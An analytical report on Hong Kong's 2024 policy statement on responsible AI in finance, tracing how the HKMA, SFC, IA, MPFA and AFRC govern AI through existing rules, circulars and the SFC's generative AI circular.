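# Hong Kong's 2024 policy statement on responsible AI in the financial market

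## Hong Kong's financial regulators and their AI rules before October 2024

On 28 October 2024 the Financial Services and the Treasury Bureau (FSTB), the Hong Kong government department that sets financial policy, issued its *Policy Statement on Responsible Application of Artificial Intelligence in the Financial Market*. The statement sets out how the government wants banks, brokers, insurers, pension trustees and accountants to use artificial intelligence, and it creates no new law. It is a useful case for studying how far a large financial centre can govern AI with its existing regulators and rules.

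### The regulators and the government's hold over them

Five bodies other than the FSTB supervise firms. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA) supervises banks, the Securities and Futures Commission (SFC) supervises brokers, fund managers and other securities firms, and the Insurance Authority (IA) supervises insurers and the agents and brokers who sell their policies. The Mandatory Provident Fund Schemes Authority (MPFA) oversees compulsory workplace pensions, and the Accounting and Financial Reporting Council (AFRC) regulates auditors and the accounting profession. A bank that also sells funds, insurance and pensions answers to several of them.

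Hong Kong deliberately put some distance between these bodies and the government. After the stock market crash of October 1987, a review committee recommended a securities regulator outside the civil service that would hold its own statutory powers and have no government representative on its board. The SFC was set up in 1989. Insurance regulation changed much later. Until the reform described in the Hong Kong Legislative Council's *Report of the Bills Committee on Insurance Companies (Amendment) Bill 2014*, the "Insurance Authority" was a single public officer supported by a government department. One reason for the reform was an international standard that insurance supervisors should be independent of both government and industry. Even so, under that Bill the Chief Executive, who heads the Hong Kong government, appoints all the IA's directors, and the Financial Secretary approves its corporate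 plan each year.

The government also kept a reserve power to give regulators orders. *Written Directions by the Chief Executive* (2001), a paper the government's Financial Services Bureau wrote for the Legislative Council, describes this power over the SFC, the HKMA and the MPFA. The provision for the AFRC is in the *Financial Reporting Council Ordinance* (2006), which set up the AFRC's predecessor. The 1988 text of the *Insurance Companies Ordinance* had a similar clause for the old one-person Insurance Authority.

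| Regulator | Provision | Terms of the power |
|---|---|---|
| HKMA | Banking Ordinance, section 10 | Any directions the Chief Executive thinks fit, general or for a particular case |
| SFC | Securities and Futures Ordinance, section 11 | Written directions, in the public interest, after consulting the SFC |
| MPFA | Mandatory Provident Fund Schemes Ordinance, section 6E(3) | General or particular directions, unless they are inconsistent with the ordinance |
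| AFRC | Financial Reporting Council Ordinance, section 14 (2006 text) | Written directions, in the public interest, after consulting the chairman |
| IA | Insurance Companies Ordinance, section 4(2) (1988 text) | General or particular directions, from the Governor |

These powers are strong on paper, and the SFC must obey any direction the Chief Executive gives it. In practice, the government treated the power to direct the SFC as a last resort and, as of 2001, had never used it. The government's paper compared the power to a loaded shotgun kept behind the door in the hope of never firing it, an image taken from William O. Douglas, who chaired the American securities regulator in the 1930s. The same paper described the SFC as not answerable to the government for its day-to-day use of its powers.

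All of these powers belong, or belonged, to the head of government, not to the FSTB, which issued the policy statement in its own name and cited none of these sections. The FSTB could, however, announce measures that the regulators were ready to take. The two sides were plainly in contact, since the HKMA had sent the Secretary for Financial Services and the Treasury a copy of its circular on generative AI two months before the statement.

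### What binds a firm and what does not

Hong Kong had no dedicated AI statute in 2024. It still had none in spring 2026, according to an overview by the law firm HSF Kramer with entries up to March. Laws on personal data, intellectual property, discrimination and cybersecurity apply to AI by default. The authority of any AI rule in finance therefore depends on the type of document that contains it.

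An ordinance is a statute passed by the Legislative Council, and it binds everyone within its scope. Some ordinances allow a regulator to issue guidelines, which have less legal force. Under section 13 of the AFRC's 2006 ordinance, a guideline is not legislation, and nobody incurs civil or criminal liability merely by contravening one. But a court may admit the guideline in evidence, and either party may rely on a breach or on compliance to help prove its case. According to the MPFA's *Legislation & Regulations* page, its guidelines are also not legislation, and a breach alone creates no liability.

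A circular is less formal still. It is a letter from a regulator telling the firms it supervises how it expects them to meet their duties. Freshfields' *Hong Kong financial regulators issue rules on the use of AI* (2024) describes the HKMA's AI circulars as not legally binding, though they set out what the HKMA expects, and calls the SFC's circular of November 2024 mandatory. This label probably matters less than the underlying duty. When the MPFA wrote to pension firms about automated advice, it reminded them that the existing conduct rules apply whether an adviser works in person or online. A firm that gave unsuitable advice through software would breach those rules even if the MPFA had never sent the letter.

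A policy statement records the government's stance and contains nothing for a firm to breach. For their obligations, the FSTB pointed firms to the regulators' existing rules and guidelines, which it considered to have already "suitably reflected" the risks of AI. In October 2024, that was much truer of some regulators than of others.

### Banks

Banks had by far the most guidance. The HKMA surveyed them in the third quarter of 2019 and found that many were using AI or planning to. On 1 November it sent them *High-level Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a circular with twelve principles. The HKMA kept the principles general because it feared that rigid requirements would hold the technology back, and it let banks apply them in proportion to the risk of each use.

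The board and senior management remain accountable for all AI-driven decisions, including those of systems that decide automatically and learn from experience. Banks should be able to explain an application to everyone concerned, in detail that matches its importance, with "no black-box excuse", as the HKMA put it. They should validate a model before launch, preferably with someone independent involved, keep audit logs to investigate problems, and check outside vendors against the same principles. They have to keep checking after launch because a model that learns from live data can change its behaviour. The HKMA also warned of data poisoning, where an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from. A bank should be able to suspend an AI application promptly and fall back on staff or a conventional process. In 2019 the HKMA already mentioned the "human-in-the-loop", an arrangement in which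 people keep control of the decision, but only as one example of a control, alongside risk limits and sample checks.

Four days later, the HKMA issued a second circular, *Consumer Protection in respect of Use of Big Data Analytics* (2019). Banks had said they would welcome guidance on the subject. The circular covers governance and accountability, fairness, transparency and disclosure, and data privacy and protection. Under fairness, banks should not deny anyone basic banking services without justification, and they should allow manual intervention where an automated system might lend irresponsibly. Banks should tell customers that AI powers a service before they use it, and give them a way to query a decision and ask for a review. On request, and where appropriate, banks should explain what kinds of data they used and what factors affected the outcome. The HKMA exempted systems that look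 for fraud and money laundering from this duty.

Both circulars were issued before generative AI, which produces new text, images, audio or video from patterns learned in training data, became publicly available. The HKMA addressed it on 19 August 2024 in *Consumer Protection in respect of Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*. It told banks to apply the four headings from 2019 to generative AI, with additions for what the HKMA saw as greater risks, namely models too complex to explain and "hallucination", where a model produces a plausible answer that is wrong, incomplete or irrelevant.

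The board stays accountable, and now has to consider the effect on customers through an appropriate committee. Banks must define the scope of each customer-facing application, so that nobody uses it for something else, and must tell customers that they are using generative AI, for what purpose, and with what limitations. The HKMA also asked for a human in the loop to make sure that outputs are accurate and not misleading, "in particular" during the early stage of deployment, but did not specify in the circular when that stage ends. During the same stage, it asked banks to let customers opt out of generative AI or call for human intervention in a decision, but only "as far as practicable". A bank that cannot offer an opt-out should provide a channel for reviewing decisions, and the HKMA will accept other measures with the same effect. Freshfields summarised this as a requirement to let customers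 opt out or request human intervention, which is firmer than the HKMA's wording.

The HKMA was also pressing banks to use more AI. In the August circular it encouraged them to use AI to identify vulnerable customers and send fraud alerts, and in the same month it opened the GenA.I. Sandbox, a scheme for testing generative AI under supervision. On 9 September 2024, according to HSF Kramer, it went further and asked banks with significant operations in Hong Kong to consider using AI to monitor for money laundering, and to submit a feasibility study and an implementation plan by the end of March 2025. By November 2025, 48 institutions had completed the study, and the vast majority agreed that AI was useful for this purpose. The HKMA was therefore already both promoting AI and urging caution in its supervision of banks when the FSTB announced the same approach in October 2024.

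### Insurers, pension firms, brokers and auditors

There was less guidance on AI outside banking. In the policy statement, the FSTB says that in 2023 the Insurance Authority (IA) outlined the responsibilities of insurers and intermediaries who use chatbots. This appears to refer to *Chatting about Chatbots and AI*, an article in the May 2023 issue of the IA's periodical *Conduct In Focus*. The article ends with a notice that its views are those of a single author, not of the IA more generally.

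The article is nonetheless clear that whoever deploys a chatbot is responsible for what it tells customers. Selling insurance and advising on it are "regulated activities", which only licensed or authorised people and companies may carry on, and a chatbot is software that holds no licence. The article therefore rejects the idea that a firm could blame its chatbot for bad advice. An insurer would also have to satisfy the IA's existing guidelines on risk management and cybersecurity, and the one on outsourcing if another company hosts the chatbot. The article is less certain that a chatbot could meet the conduct rules at all, because they require honesty and judgement about a particular customer's interests, and a human agent may notice things that the customer never types. This is a sensible reading of the law, but it is hard to call it a rule on AI. In December 2024, Freshfields still found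 that the IA had issued no specific guidelines on AI.

The MPFA's contribution was more substantial, though narrow. In *Guidance on Offering Robo-Advisor Service* (2024), a circular of 8 February 2024, it addressed programs that use AI to advise people on which pension funds to choose. It set out six principles and called them minimum standards:

- The firm that offers the service must oversee and test its algorithms, and stays responsible when an outside supplier helps to build or run them.
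- It must explain in simple terms how the algorithms work, what they assume and what their limits and risks are.
- Advice must suit the individual member, and the program should avoid forecasting a fund's performance.
- If a member picks a fund riskier than the assessment supports, the program must issue an alert and obtain the member's acknowledgement, and the firm must keep the record for at least seven years.
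- Members' information is confidential.
- The firm needs adequate procedures for complaints.

The MPFA accepted that a robo-advisor has no person on hand to explain a question or notice that two answers contradict each other. It asked for clear questionnaires, explanatory pop-ups, and alerts when responses look inconsistent, rather than human involvement. Six months later, the HKMA wanted people to check the output of generative AI. The difference is defensible, because a questionnaire that leads to a list of funds can go wrong in far fewer ways than a model that composes its own answers. The MPFA's terms did not deter Manulife (2024), a large insurer and pension provider, which announced a pilot of its first pension robo-advisor on 6 May, three months after the circular.

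The FSTB named no AI document for brokers and fund managers. It wrote that the SFC's existing rules covered the risks, in line with the recommendations of the International Organization of Securities Commissions, the global body of securities regulators. The FSTB's list of earlier guidance has no entry for the AFRC.

### Personal data

The Privacy Commissioner for Personal Data, who oversees the Personal Data (Privacy) Ordinance, issued AI guidance that applied to all these sectors. The first document, *Guidance on the Ethical Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, was published in August 2021. According to HSF Kramer, it has seven principles, under which organisations should answer for what their AI does, keep people overseeing it, make its workings open and understandable, protect personal data, treat people fairly, make sure that the AI does some good, and keep it dependable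 and secure. On 11 June 2024 the Commissioner added the *Artificial Intelligence: Model Personal Data Protection Framework*, with recommendations for organisations that procure and use AI, including generative AI. The framework covers governance strategy, risk assessment, the management of models and communication with the people affected.

Organisations must comply with the ordinance, but following either document is voluntary. In August 2024, the HKMA told banks to "pay due regard" to both documents, which gave them some extra weight. In February 2025, the Commissioner checked 60 local organisations, including how far they had adopted the model framework, and found no breach of the ordinance.

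### Why the government acted in 2024

The FSTB explained its interest in AI by citing the central government's "AI+" campaign, which first appeared in Beijing's annual work report in March 2024 and aims to develop the digital economy. It also cited figures on mainland China's strength in AI, including that over 60% of AI patents in 2022 originated there.

The other was demand at home. The FSTB cited a 2023 survey in which 38% of financial institutions in Hong Kong had adopted generative AI, the highest share of any market covered, against a global average of 26%. Finastra, which ran the survey, sells software to financial institutions and so has an interest in the result. Gibson Dunn's *Hong Kong Monetary Authority Guidance on Gen AI Use in Customer-Facing Applications* (2024) reports that in the HKMA's own 2024 survey, 39% of institutions had adopted generative AI or planned to. The share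 already using it was presumably lower, which is a reason for some caution about Finastra's 38% a year earlier, although the samples differed. That August, the HKMA described the banking sector as "still at an early stage", using generative AI mostly for internal chatbots and coding.

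## What the statement of 28 October 2024 says

The FSTB released the policy statement on the opening morning of Hong Kong FinTech Week, an annual conference for the financial technology industry. The statement has 19 numbered paragraphs and two annexes. The first twelve paragraphs mostly describe AI, its uses and its risks, and the last seven list what the government, the regulators and others were doing or planned to do.

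### Three attributes and two tracks

In paragraph 8, the FSTB says AI in finance has three attributes, which it calls the three "Ds". AI is data-driven, since finance relies on data, and software that analyses data well makes firms more efficient and competitive. It is double-edged, because improper use brings considerable risks that firms should mitigate. It is also dynamic, meaning that it will help to create new kinds of business.

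Paragraph 9 sets out the dual-track approach. "Given the nature of AI", the FSTB considers it best to promote adoption while addressing challenges such as cybersecurity, data privacy and the protection of intellectual property. The three attributes give only weak support for this policy, since most technologies that banks have bought in the past fifty years would fit all of them. The FSTB calls the policy "a balancing act", but it gives no rule for cases where the two tracks conflict, for example when checks by staff would cancel out the savings that made an AI system worth buying.

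In the statement's most far-reaching sentence, part of a passage on AI's benefits and risks, the FSTB writes that AI "should not replace human judgment and analysis" and that firms should treat it as a tool that complements people. The FSTB does not specify whether this applies to every decision. On a strict reading, it would rule out some of the current uses in Hong Kong that Annex B lists with apparent approval, which include credit assessment by banks and algorithms that "make data-driven investment decisions". A footnote on the "human-in-the-loop" sets a standard that is easier to meet, requiring only that people keep control of the decision-making process. A firm could arguably do that by setting limits and correcting errors, without reviewing each decision. The difference between the two readings became more important once firms began to use AI agents.

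### Promoting adoption

Paragraph 10 lists six opportunities. AI can gather and analyse information for investment research, help to manage portfolios, answer customers around the clock, assess risk, detect fraud and money laundering, and take over routine tasks. According to Annex B, firms in Hong Kong were already doing much of this. Banks used AI in chatbots and identity checks, insurers had an industry-wide database for detecting fraudulent claims, and auditors used AI to look for irregularities in accounts. The FSTB did not quantify the gains it expected.

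The practical help is in paragraph 14, where the FSTB encourages firms to use the AI models and computing facilities already on the market. It names only one model, InvestLM, from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST). Annex A mentions a new supercomputing centre at Cyberport, the government-owned technology park, and a three-year, HK$3 billion subsidy for using it. But the subsidy is mainly for users pursuing scientific breakthroughs, so it leaves out the typical small broker or accounting firm.

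InvestLM is a large language model, the type of AI behind chatbots, that HKUST researchers adapted for finance. *InvestLM* (Yang, Tang and Tam, 2023) describes the first version. The researchers started from LLaMA-65B, a general model from the American company Meta, and trained it further on only 1,335 examples of financial questions and tasks with good answers. The largest group, 329, came from Chartered Financial Analyst exams. Others came from textbooks, academic journals, company filings and an online forum. The researchers reasoned that a large model acquires nearly all its knowledge in its original training, so a small, carefully chosen set of examples is enough to teach it how to answer.

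To test InvestLM, Yang and colleagues wrote 30 questions on markets and investment and asked six financial experts to compare its answers with those of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude-2. The experts rated InvestLM as comparable to or better than the two GPT models, but mostly preferred Claude-2. The model's own developers ran this small test in August 2023, and the other three models are now long out of date.

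The experts also found that the GPT models often gave vague answers to questions about investment, while InvestLM's answers were more definite. When asked whether to buy, hold or sell railway shares after one company's weak results, InvestLM suggested "hold", while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 listed things to consider. HKUST Business School (2024) later advertised this quality as "mitigating over-alignment issues", meaning roughly that general-purpose models are too cautious to be useful on investment. A professional who checks the answers may well prefer definite ones. But this is an odd selling point for the only model named in a statement on responsible AI, because a firm that passed such answers on to retail customers could end up giving them investment advice.

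Under paragraph 14, HKUST would help firms run InvestLM on their own computers ("on-premises"), which can keep confidential data in-house. Firms could also use it on HKUST's computers through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets a firm's own software send requests to the model. They could fine-tune it (train it further) to produce versions that fit Hong Kong's financial rules and languages.

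Paragraph 12(e) explains that the offer was aimed at smaller firms because they may lack the resources to access AI models and so lose ground to multinationals. RTHK's *Govt announces AI policy statement for finance market* (2024) reports that Christopher Hui, the Secretary for Financial Services and the Treasury, said at the launch that small firms, including accountants, would be able to "try for themselves" how AI could improve their work. Restrictions by developers were another obstacle. In a question that the Hong Kong Government published that December, the lawmaker Dominic Lee cited reports that the developer of ChatGPT had restricted API access from Hong Kong in July.

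In November 2024, HKUST opened a free web platform with an updated InvestLM, built on Meta's newer LLaMA 3.1. The model had about 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Accounts were limited, and HKUST Business School planned to select applicants if too many registered. On 28 November, the HKMA added that banks could test and fine-tune the model in its GenA.I. Sandbox, with help from the research team on problems such as bias, as Caproasia's *HKMA & Cyberport Joint Initiative GenA.I. Sandbox Onboards HKUST Business School InvestLM* reports.

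The platform did less than paragraph 14 had suggested. According to HKUST Business School's undated *FAQ*, it does not accept files, so users have to type or paste in their text. It also lacks open-ended chat and real-time data. API access is planned but not yet available, although firms can ask for help with on-premises use and fine-tuning. HKUST said it would watch demand before deciding how widely to open the service. Neither HKUST nor the government appears to have published how many firms signed up, so it is hard to know whether InvestLM helped the small firms it was meant for.

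### Managing the risks

The FSTB begins the second track with a general expectation, in paragraph 12, that financial institutions "should formulate an AI governance strategy" to direct how they implement and use AI. They should also take a risk-based approach to buying, using and managing AI, so that the type and extent of the safeguards are proportionate to the risk. A bank would therefore check a model that assesses loan applications more closely than one that summarises the news.

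The FSTB did not define risk categories, say whether a firm's board must approve the strategy, or set a deadline for adopting one. Oswald Chan (2024) reported in the China Daily article *HKSAR government unveils policy blueprint for AI development* that institutions "must" adopt such a strategy, which is stronger than the FSTB's "should".

Paragraph 12 then sorts the risks into seven groups. The first covers cybersecurity, data privacy and intellectual property, the three challenges the FSTB names when it introduces the dual-track approach. That introduction does not mention the other six groups. AI systems train on vast amounts of data, some of it personal or confidential, and attackers may try to manipulate a model into giving wrong answers. The FSTB asks firms to protect both the data and the model, and to comply with privacy law.

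Bias and hallucination make up the second group. A model that learns from data with too little variety may generalise unfairly, and the remedy is balanced and representative training data. This is good advice for a developer but of limited use to a firm that buys a finished model. Even the InvestLM team did not choose the data behind LLaMA, which they wrote "might encompass financial content". Hallucination happens because a model predicts from patterns and may not capture how facts relate to each other. The FSTB wants people to evaluate and correct the output, and firms to keep monitoring their systems for "model drift", a decline in performance over time.

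The third group covers transparency. To reduce the risk of discrimination, the FSTB asks firms that build models to define the key principles behind the algorithms, particularly where a model makes business decisions. It also asks firms to keep customers and investors well informed about how far they use AI, so that people can understand what happens to their data and control it. Unlike the HKMA's August circular, the statement does not mention an opt-out.

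The fourth group, financial stability, contains two problems. Training AI takes so much computing power that only the large cloud providers can handle it, so many firms may depend on the same few suppliers. Firms may also come to rely on similar models trained on the same data, and these models may "herd". If many of them react to bad news by selling the same shares, prices fall further than they otherwise would. The FSTB wants each firm to have a contingency plan in case a provider or a model fails. That helps with an outage but not with herding, which can happen when every model is working as its owner intended. A regulator could see that competing firms use similar models, which an individual firm can hardly do, but the FSTB proposed no monitoring specifically for this purpose.

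Unequal access to AI is the fifth group, and InvestLM is the main answer to it.

The sixth group covers fraud, cybercrime and "social engineering", in which criminals manipulate people into sending money or giving away information. The FSTB mentions deepfakes, realistic but false videos and images, that have lured people into fraudulent investments. It calls for better detection systems and for firms to share what works. In paragraph 17 it adds that the police exchange intelligence with Interpol, foreign police forces and the AI industry, and follow new criminal methods, including deepfakes.

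The most concrete police measure, described in a footnote, is Scameter, a search engine for scams that the police launched in September 2022. Banks use its data in their Suspicious Account Alerts, which warn customers when a transfer carries a high risk of fraud. The alerts at first covered only Faster Payment System transfers that used a phone number, email address or similar identifier. In August 2024 the police and the HKMA extended them to internet banking and bank branches. The alerts are useful against any kind of fraud, and may well warn a deepfake victim before the money is sent. But they depend on information about the recipient, so they would presumably miss an account that nobody had yet linked to a scam.

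The last risk the statement covers is job displacement. The FSTB says AI may displace low-level staff who do repetitive work, and may also affect middle managers who oversee operations and data analysis. Paragraph 10 presents the same automation as an opportunity, because it frees staff for more complex tasks. The FSTB's remedy is retraining. In paragraph 19 it promises training and subsidies, but for fintech specialists rather than the people whose jobs are most at risk.

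For the first four groups, the FSTB mostly expects firms to act. On fraud and jobs, it writes that better detection and new skills are "needed" but doesn't say who should provide them. The government itself commits to promote prudent use, monitor the market, educate the public through the Investor and Financial Education Council, and support training. The statement attaches no penalty to any of the remedies.

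### Intellectual property and the copyright reform

In its main policy, the FSTB names cybersecurity, privacy and intellectual property as challenges, but it gives firms no specific safeguard for intellectual property. For cybersecurity, firms know they should protect their data and models, and for privacy they have a statute and the Privacy Commissioner's guidance. The FSTB says only that protecting intellectual property is crucial, since copyrighted material could end up in training data. It could, for example, have told firms to ask suppliers whether they had licences for that material.

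The statement's only measure on intellectual property is in Annex A, which mentions a consultation on copyright law that another department, the Commerce and Economic Development Bureau, held from July to September 2024. The main proposal, an exception for text and data mining, would make it easier to train AI on other people's work. Text and data mining is the use of software to find patterns in large collections of works, and it includes training AI models. According to LexBlog, such an exception lets people use copyright works for computational analysis without the owners' permission. Clifford Chance's *Hong Kong government proposes to introduce copyright exception* (2024) notes that it would cover both commercial and non-commercial use. It would not apply where a licensing scheme was available or the owner had opted out.

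Copyright owners objected to the exception. The Copyright Alliance argued in *Public Consultation on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence (2024)* that it would undermine creators' fundamental rights and might breach international obligations. The government received 62 written submissions, with input from 24 copyright holders, according to The Standard's *Public backs copyright exemptions to boost AI development*. That headline somewhat overstates the support. According to The Standard's *Govt to introduce AI exceptions to copyright law*, the bureau told lawmakers that most respondents "except for copyright owners" were in favour, and the supporters it listed were technology companies, lawyers and business groups.

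*Hong Kong eyes bill on AI copyright exception* (Li, 2025) reports that in February 2025 the government still planned to introduce a bill in the first half of the year, despite intense opposition from creative and media companies, including Sony Music Entertainment. To reassure them, the Director of Intellectual Property said that owners could opt out just by declaring that they refused to let others use their works, according to Wong's *Copyright owners get to opt out amid AI law fears*. Hogan Lovells wrote that the government hoped to pass the bill before the Legislative Council's term ended.

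It missed that target. HKU's *Text and Data Mining (TDM) Exception* (2025), a guide for researchers at the University of Hong Kong, reported that there was still no news of a bill after the council's last regular meeting of 2025. In December 2025 AVIA (2025), an association of video companies in Asia, was still arguing about the proposed exception. It is unclear whether the reform advanced in 2026. Without the exception, a financial firm that trains a model on other people's articles or research reports needs a licence or some other legal ground.

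### Why the government chose a policy statement

Financial Secretary Paul Chan gave part of the reasoning at the launch, in *Speech by FS at Hong Kong FinTech Week 2024* (2024). He said the government embraced both blockchain and AI but was mindful of the risks to consumers, investors and the financial system, so "balanced, proportionate regulation" was necessary. He listed the three familiar challenges and added concerns about jobs and ethics.

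The same principle produced very different results for digital assets and AI. Chan said that platforms for trading digital assets had needed a licence since 2023, and that the government planned to introduce a law on stablecoins, digital tokens that aim to hold a steady value, before the end of the year. For AI there was only the policy statement. He did not explain the difference. A plausible reason is that many digital asset platforms were new businesses outside the existing licensing system, whereas a bank or broker that adopts AI already has a licence and a supervisor.

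This fits paragraph 15, which claims that existing rules suitably reflect the risks of AI and leaves regulators to update them. The government kept this position in the following months, and the Legislative Council's *Background brief on the development of financial technologies in Hong Kong* (2025), written for a meeting in April 2025, repeats the claim almost word for word.

Another reason was the speed of change. In the Hong Kong Government's press release for the launch, *Government issues Policy Statement on Responsible Application of Artificial Intelligence*, Chan said that AI was "constantly evolving", so officials would monitor the market and learn from the mainland and overseas. A policy statement is easier to revise than a statute, though neither minister is on record making that argument at the launch.

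Chan, speaking to investors and company founders, praised Hong Kong's "pro-business and pro-innovation regulatory system". Hui put more emphasis on caution and told the conference that the key word was "responsible", according to Hong Kong FinTech Week (2024). Luanne Lim, who ran HSBC's Hong Kong business, said the dual-track approach was encouraging for banks and fintech companies, but warned that the risks of generative AI increase once it deals with customers.

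The AI statement announced no bill, though a policy statement need not rule out later legislation. The government issued a policy statement on virtual assets in October 2022, and a licensing regime for trading platforms took effect in June 2023. That statement, however, set out plans for regulation, according to the Legislative Council brief.

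## What the statement asked of each regulator, and what followed in 2024 and 2025

In paragraph 15, the FSTB claims that existing rules already suitably reflect the risks of AI, but it gives "explainable AI" (models whose outputs people can understand) as an example of a development that might call for an update. Paragraph 16 lists what each regulator would do next. The FSTB made no rules of its own, so the statement's effect depends largely on these two paragraphs.

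### Whether the existing rules were enough

The main argument for relying on existing rules is that they govern how a firm treats its customers and leave it free to choose its tools. A client who loses money on an unsuitable fund is equally harmed whether a person or a language model picked it. Such rules also outlast any particular model, and a firm can't avoid them by arguing that its software isn't AI.

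The HKMA calls its approach "risk-based" and "technology-neutral", according to its head of banking conduct, Alan Au (2025), in *Keynote Speech at "Risk & Compliance Re-imagined" Seminar*. One of his examples is certain investment sales, which banks normally have to audio-record. Since December 2024 they have been able to use digital tools instead, such as a step-by-step online process, provided that customers get equivalent protection and the bank keeps reliable evidence for any dispute.

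Two international reports published soon after the statement gave the FSTB's claim qualified support. In *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (November 2024), the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators worldwide, found that existing frameworks address many of the weaknesses linked to AI but might not be comprehensive enough. It was concerned about dependence on a few suppliers and about markets moving together, and urged authorities to monitor AI more closely. In *Regulating AI in the financial sector* (FSI Insights No. 63, December 2024), Crisanto and colleagues at the Bank for International Settlements argued that AI mostly makes familiar risks worse, so existing rules largely cover it, though regulators may need to give more guidance in areas such as model risk, data and outside suppliers.

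The FSTB's claim is therefore defensible as a description of the law, but weaker as a description of the guidance. A duty to give suitable advice does not specify how a broker should test a chatbot, and rules that apply to one firm at a time do not address herding. The FSTB wrote that the SFC's existing rules already covered the risks, then announced that the SFC would issue a circular on generative AI within about a month.

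### What the regulators promised

| Regulator | Promise in paragraph 16 | Date given |
|---|---|---|
| HKMA | Run the GenA.I. Sandbox; publish a study of skills gaps in banking for 2026–2030 | Sandbox open since August 2024; study due in 2025 |
| SFC | Issue a circular on generative AI; consider further guidance in light of work by the global body of securities regulators | Circular due by November 2024 |
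| IA | Develop a Cyber Resilience Assessment Framework for insurers; survey their use of technology, with a focus on AI | None |
| MPFA | Monitor AI in the pension industry and issue guidance "if necessary" | None |
| AFRC | Assess the opportunities and risks of AI in audit firms; develop guidance for the profession | None |

The promises for insurers, pension firms and auditors were looser than those for banks and brokers. The IA's framework was to form part of its Guideline on Cybersecurity. Better cybersecurity protects an insurer's models and data, but it doesn't prevent a model from being biased or a chatbot from giving bad advice. The fintech survey was potentially more useful for AI policy, because the IA would learn which systems insurers were using before deciding whether they needed specific guidance.

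The MPFA could keep its promise without publishing anything. That was reasonable for automated advice, because it had issued detailed standards on the subject eight months earlier. But those standards cover advice to pension members, while the FSTB also lists managing pension funds' investments among the current uses of AI.

The AFRC had the most to do, since the FSTB listed no earlier AI guidance from it. Its guidance was meant to help accountants use AI while maintaining audit quality. These aims can conflict. Software that checks every entry in a company's accounts may find irregularities that a sample would miss, but if the auditor cannot explain why it flagged some entries and passed others, its results are weak evidence for an audit opinion.

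In July 2025, according to Au, the HKMA launched the third version of an anti-scam charter, extending it to technology and telecommunications companies, and planned to follow up with other regulators. The charter's principles include checking advertisers and reporting suspected fraud. It is not specific to AI, but it fits the FSTB's call for industry-wide cooperation, and checking advertisers could stop some deepfake investment adverts before anyone sees them.

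### The SFC's circular of 12 November 2024

The SFC met its deadline, issuing its circular on generative AI language models 15 days after the policy statement, with immediate effect. According to Clifford Chance's *SFC's Circular to licensed corporations* (2024), the SFC had seen firms use these models to answer clients' questions, summarise information, write research reports, inform investment decisions and generate computer code. It supported responsible use, but worried that it is easier to launch a product without proper safeguards when anyone can operate the model in plain language. Users may also trust answers too much because they sound human.

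The circular applies to licensed corporations (companies the SFC licenses to carry on securities or futures business) when they use these models in their regulated activities. A&O Shearman's *Hong Kong SFC issues circular on the use of generative AI* explains that it applies whether the model comes from the firm itself, a group company, an outside supplier or an open-source project. Other AI, such as a trading algorithm without a language model, remains subject only to the SFC's general rules.

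The SFC organised its expectations around four core principles:

- Senior management is responsible for the model throughout its life, from design to retirement. Staff in the business, risk, compliance and technology functions need enough knowledge of AI to manage it. A firm can delegate some of the work to a group company, but it stays responsible for compliance.
- The firm must manage the risks of the model. It should validate the model before use and after any material change, test the whole system from the user's question to the final answer, and continue to monitor it. Where practicable, the people who develop a model should not be the ones who approve it.
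- The firm must protect its systems and data. This includes periodic tests in which it attacks its own model, encryption of non-public data, and controls to keep sensitive information out of the model. It should also look for biases in the training data.
- The firm must choose its suppliers carefully and monitor them. It should assess how much it depends on each supplier and have a contingency plan.

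Under the fourth principle, a firm should also assess whether a supplier's breach of privacy or intellectual property law could materially affect the firm's use of the model. This partly fills the policy statement's gap on intellectual property.

Which requirements apply depends on what the firm does with the model. A firm that only adjusts the basic settings of an off-the-shelf product is exempt from the requirements on model development, but not from those on managing the model afterwards. The development requirements apply to firms that fine-tune a model or use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up passages in chosen documents and the model uses them to write its answer. Many firms that think of themselves as buyers of AI probably count as developers under this test.

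#### High-risk uses

The SFC generally considers it high-risk to use a language model to give clients investment recommendations, investment advice or investment research. Clifford Chance explains that faulty output could misinform clients or lead to unsuitable product recommendations. It also makes sense to separate these uses from internal ones, because an employee may spot a mistake in an internal summary, while clients often ask for advice because they can't judge the answer themselves. The SFC did not present the three uses as a complete list, so management also has to identify any other high-risk uses in its own firm.

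Debevoise's *Helpful Guidance on Managing (Non-Cybersecurity) AI Risks from Hong Kong's SFC* (2024) sets out the extra duties for these uses. The firm must improve the model's factual accuracy to a level that suits the use, and test whether it answers consistently when a question is reworded. A person must review the output for accuracy before it reaches the user. If clients deal with the model directly, the firm must tell them every time that they are dealing with AI and that its output may be wrong. For other uses, a single prominent notice can be enough.

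Human review is the most demanding of these duties. The SFC goes further than the FSTB's loose definition of "human-in-the-loop" for high-risk uses. By default, it expects someone to check each answer before it is used, though it allows some flexibility case by case. A&O Shearman notes that a blanket requirement could be impractical for tasks such as monitoring staff communications, where a model may process far more messages than people could review.

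The circular also relies on older law. Firms already had to tell the SFC about significant changes in their business and services, and the SFC reminded those planning a high-risk use to do so. It encouraged them to discuss their plans with it early, preferably while still developing the product. It also linked staff's knowledge of AI to the existing requirement to be "fit and proper". But few firms would have worked out from the general rules that they should repeat a warning at every interaction or test a model with reworded questions. The SFC was adding substantial detail to its rules in these areas, even if the FSTB had described the circular mainly as a reminder.

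The SFC acknowledged that some firms would need time to comply and promised to assess them pragmatically. Debevoise expected some firms to need significantly larger compliance budgets. The SFC later repeated the circular's main message in guidance on AI-enabled cyberattacks, according to Davis Polk's *Hong Kong SFC calls for enhanced cybersecurity measures to combat AI-enabled cyberattacks*.

### An example: a chatbot that recommends funds

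Under the circular, a broker that builds a chatbot by connecting another company's language model to a library of fund factsheets counts as a developer. Letting the chatbot recommend funds to clients is a high-risk use.

| Issue | Policy statement | SFC circular |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | The broker should have an AI governance strategy | Senior management must oversee the chatbot throughout its life, with competent staff |
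| Testing | Safeguards in proportion to risk, and ongoing monitoring | Validation before launch, tests of the whole system and of reworded questions, and ongoing monitoring |
| Checking recommendations | "Sufficient human oversight" | A person reviews each recommendation before the client sees it, subject to some flexibility |
| Informing clients | Clients should know how far the broker uses AI | At every interaction, a notice that this is AI and may be inaccurate |
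| Outside supplier | A contingency plan | Due diligence, monitoring and a contingency plan |
| Contact with the regulator | Nothing specific | Notice of significant changes to the business, and preferably early discussion |

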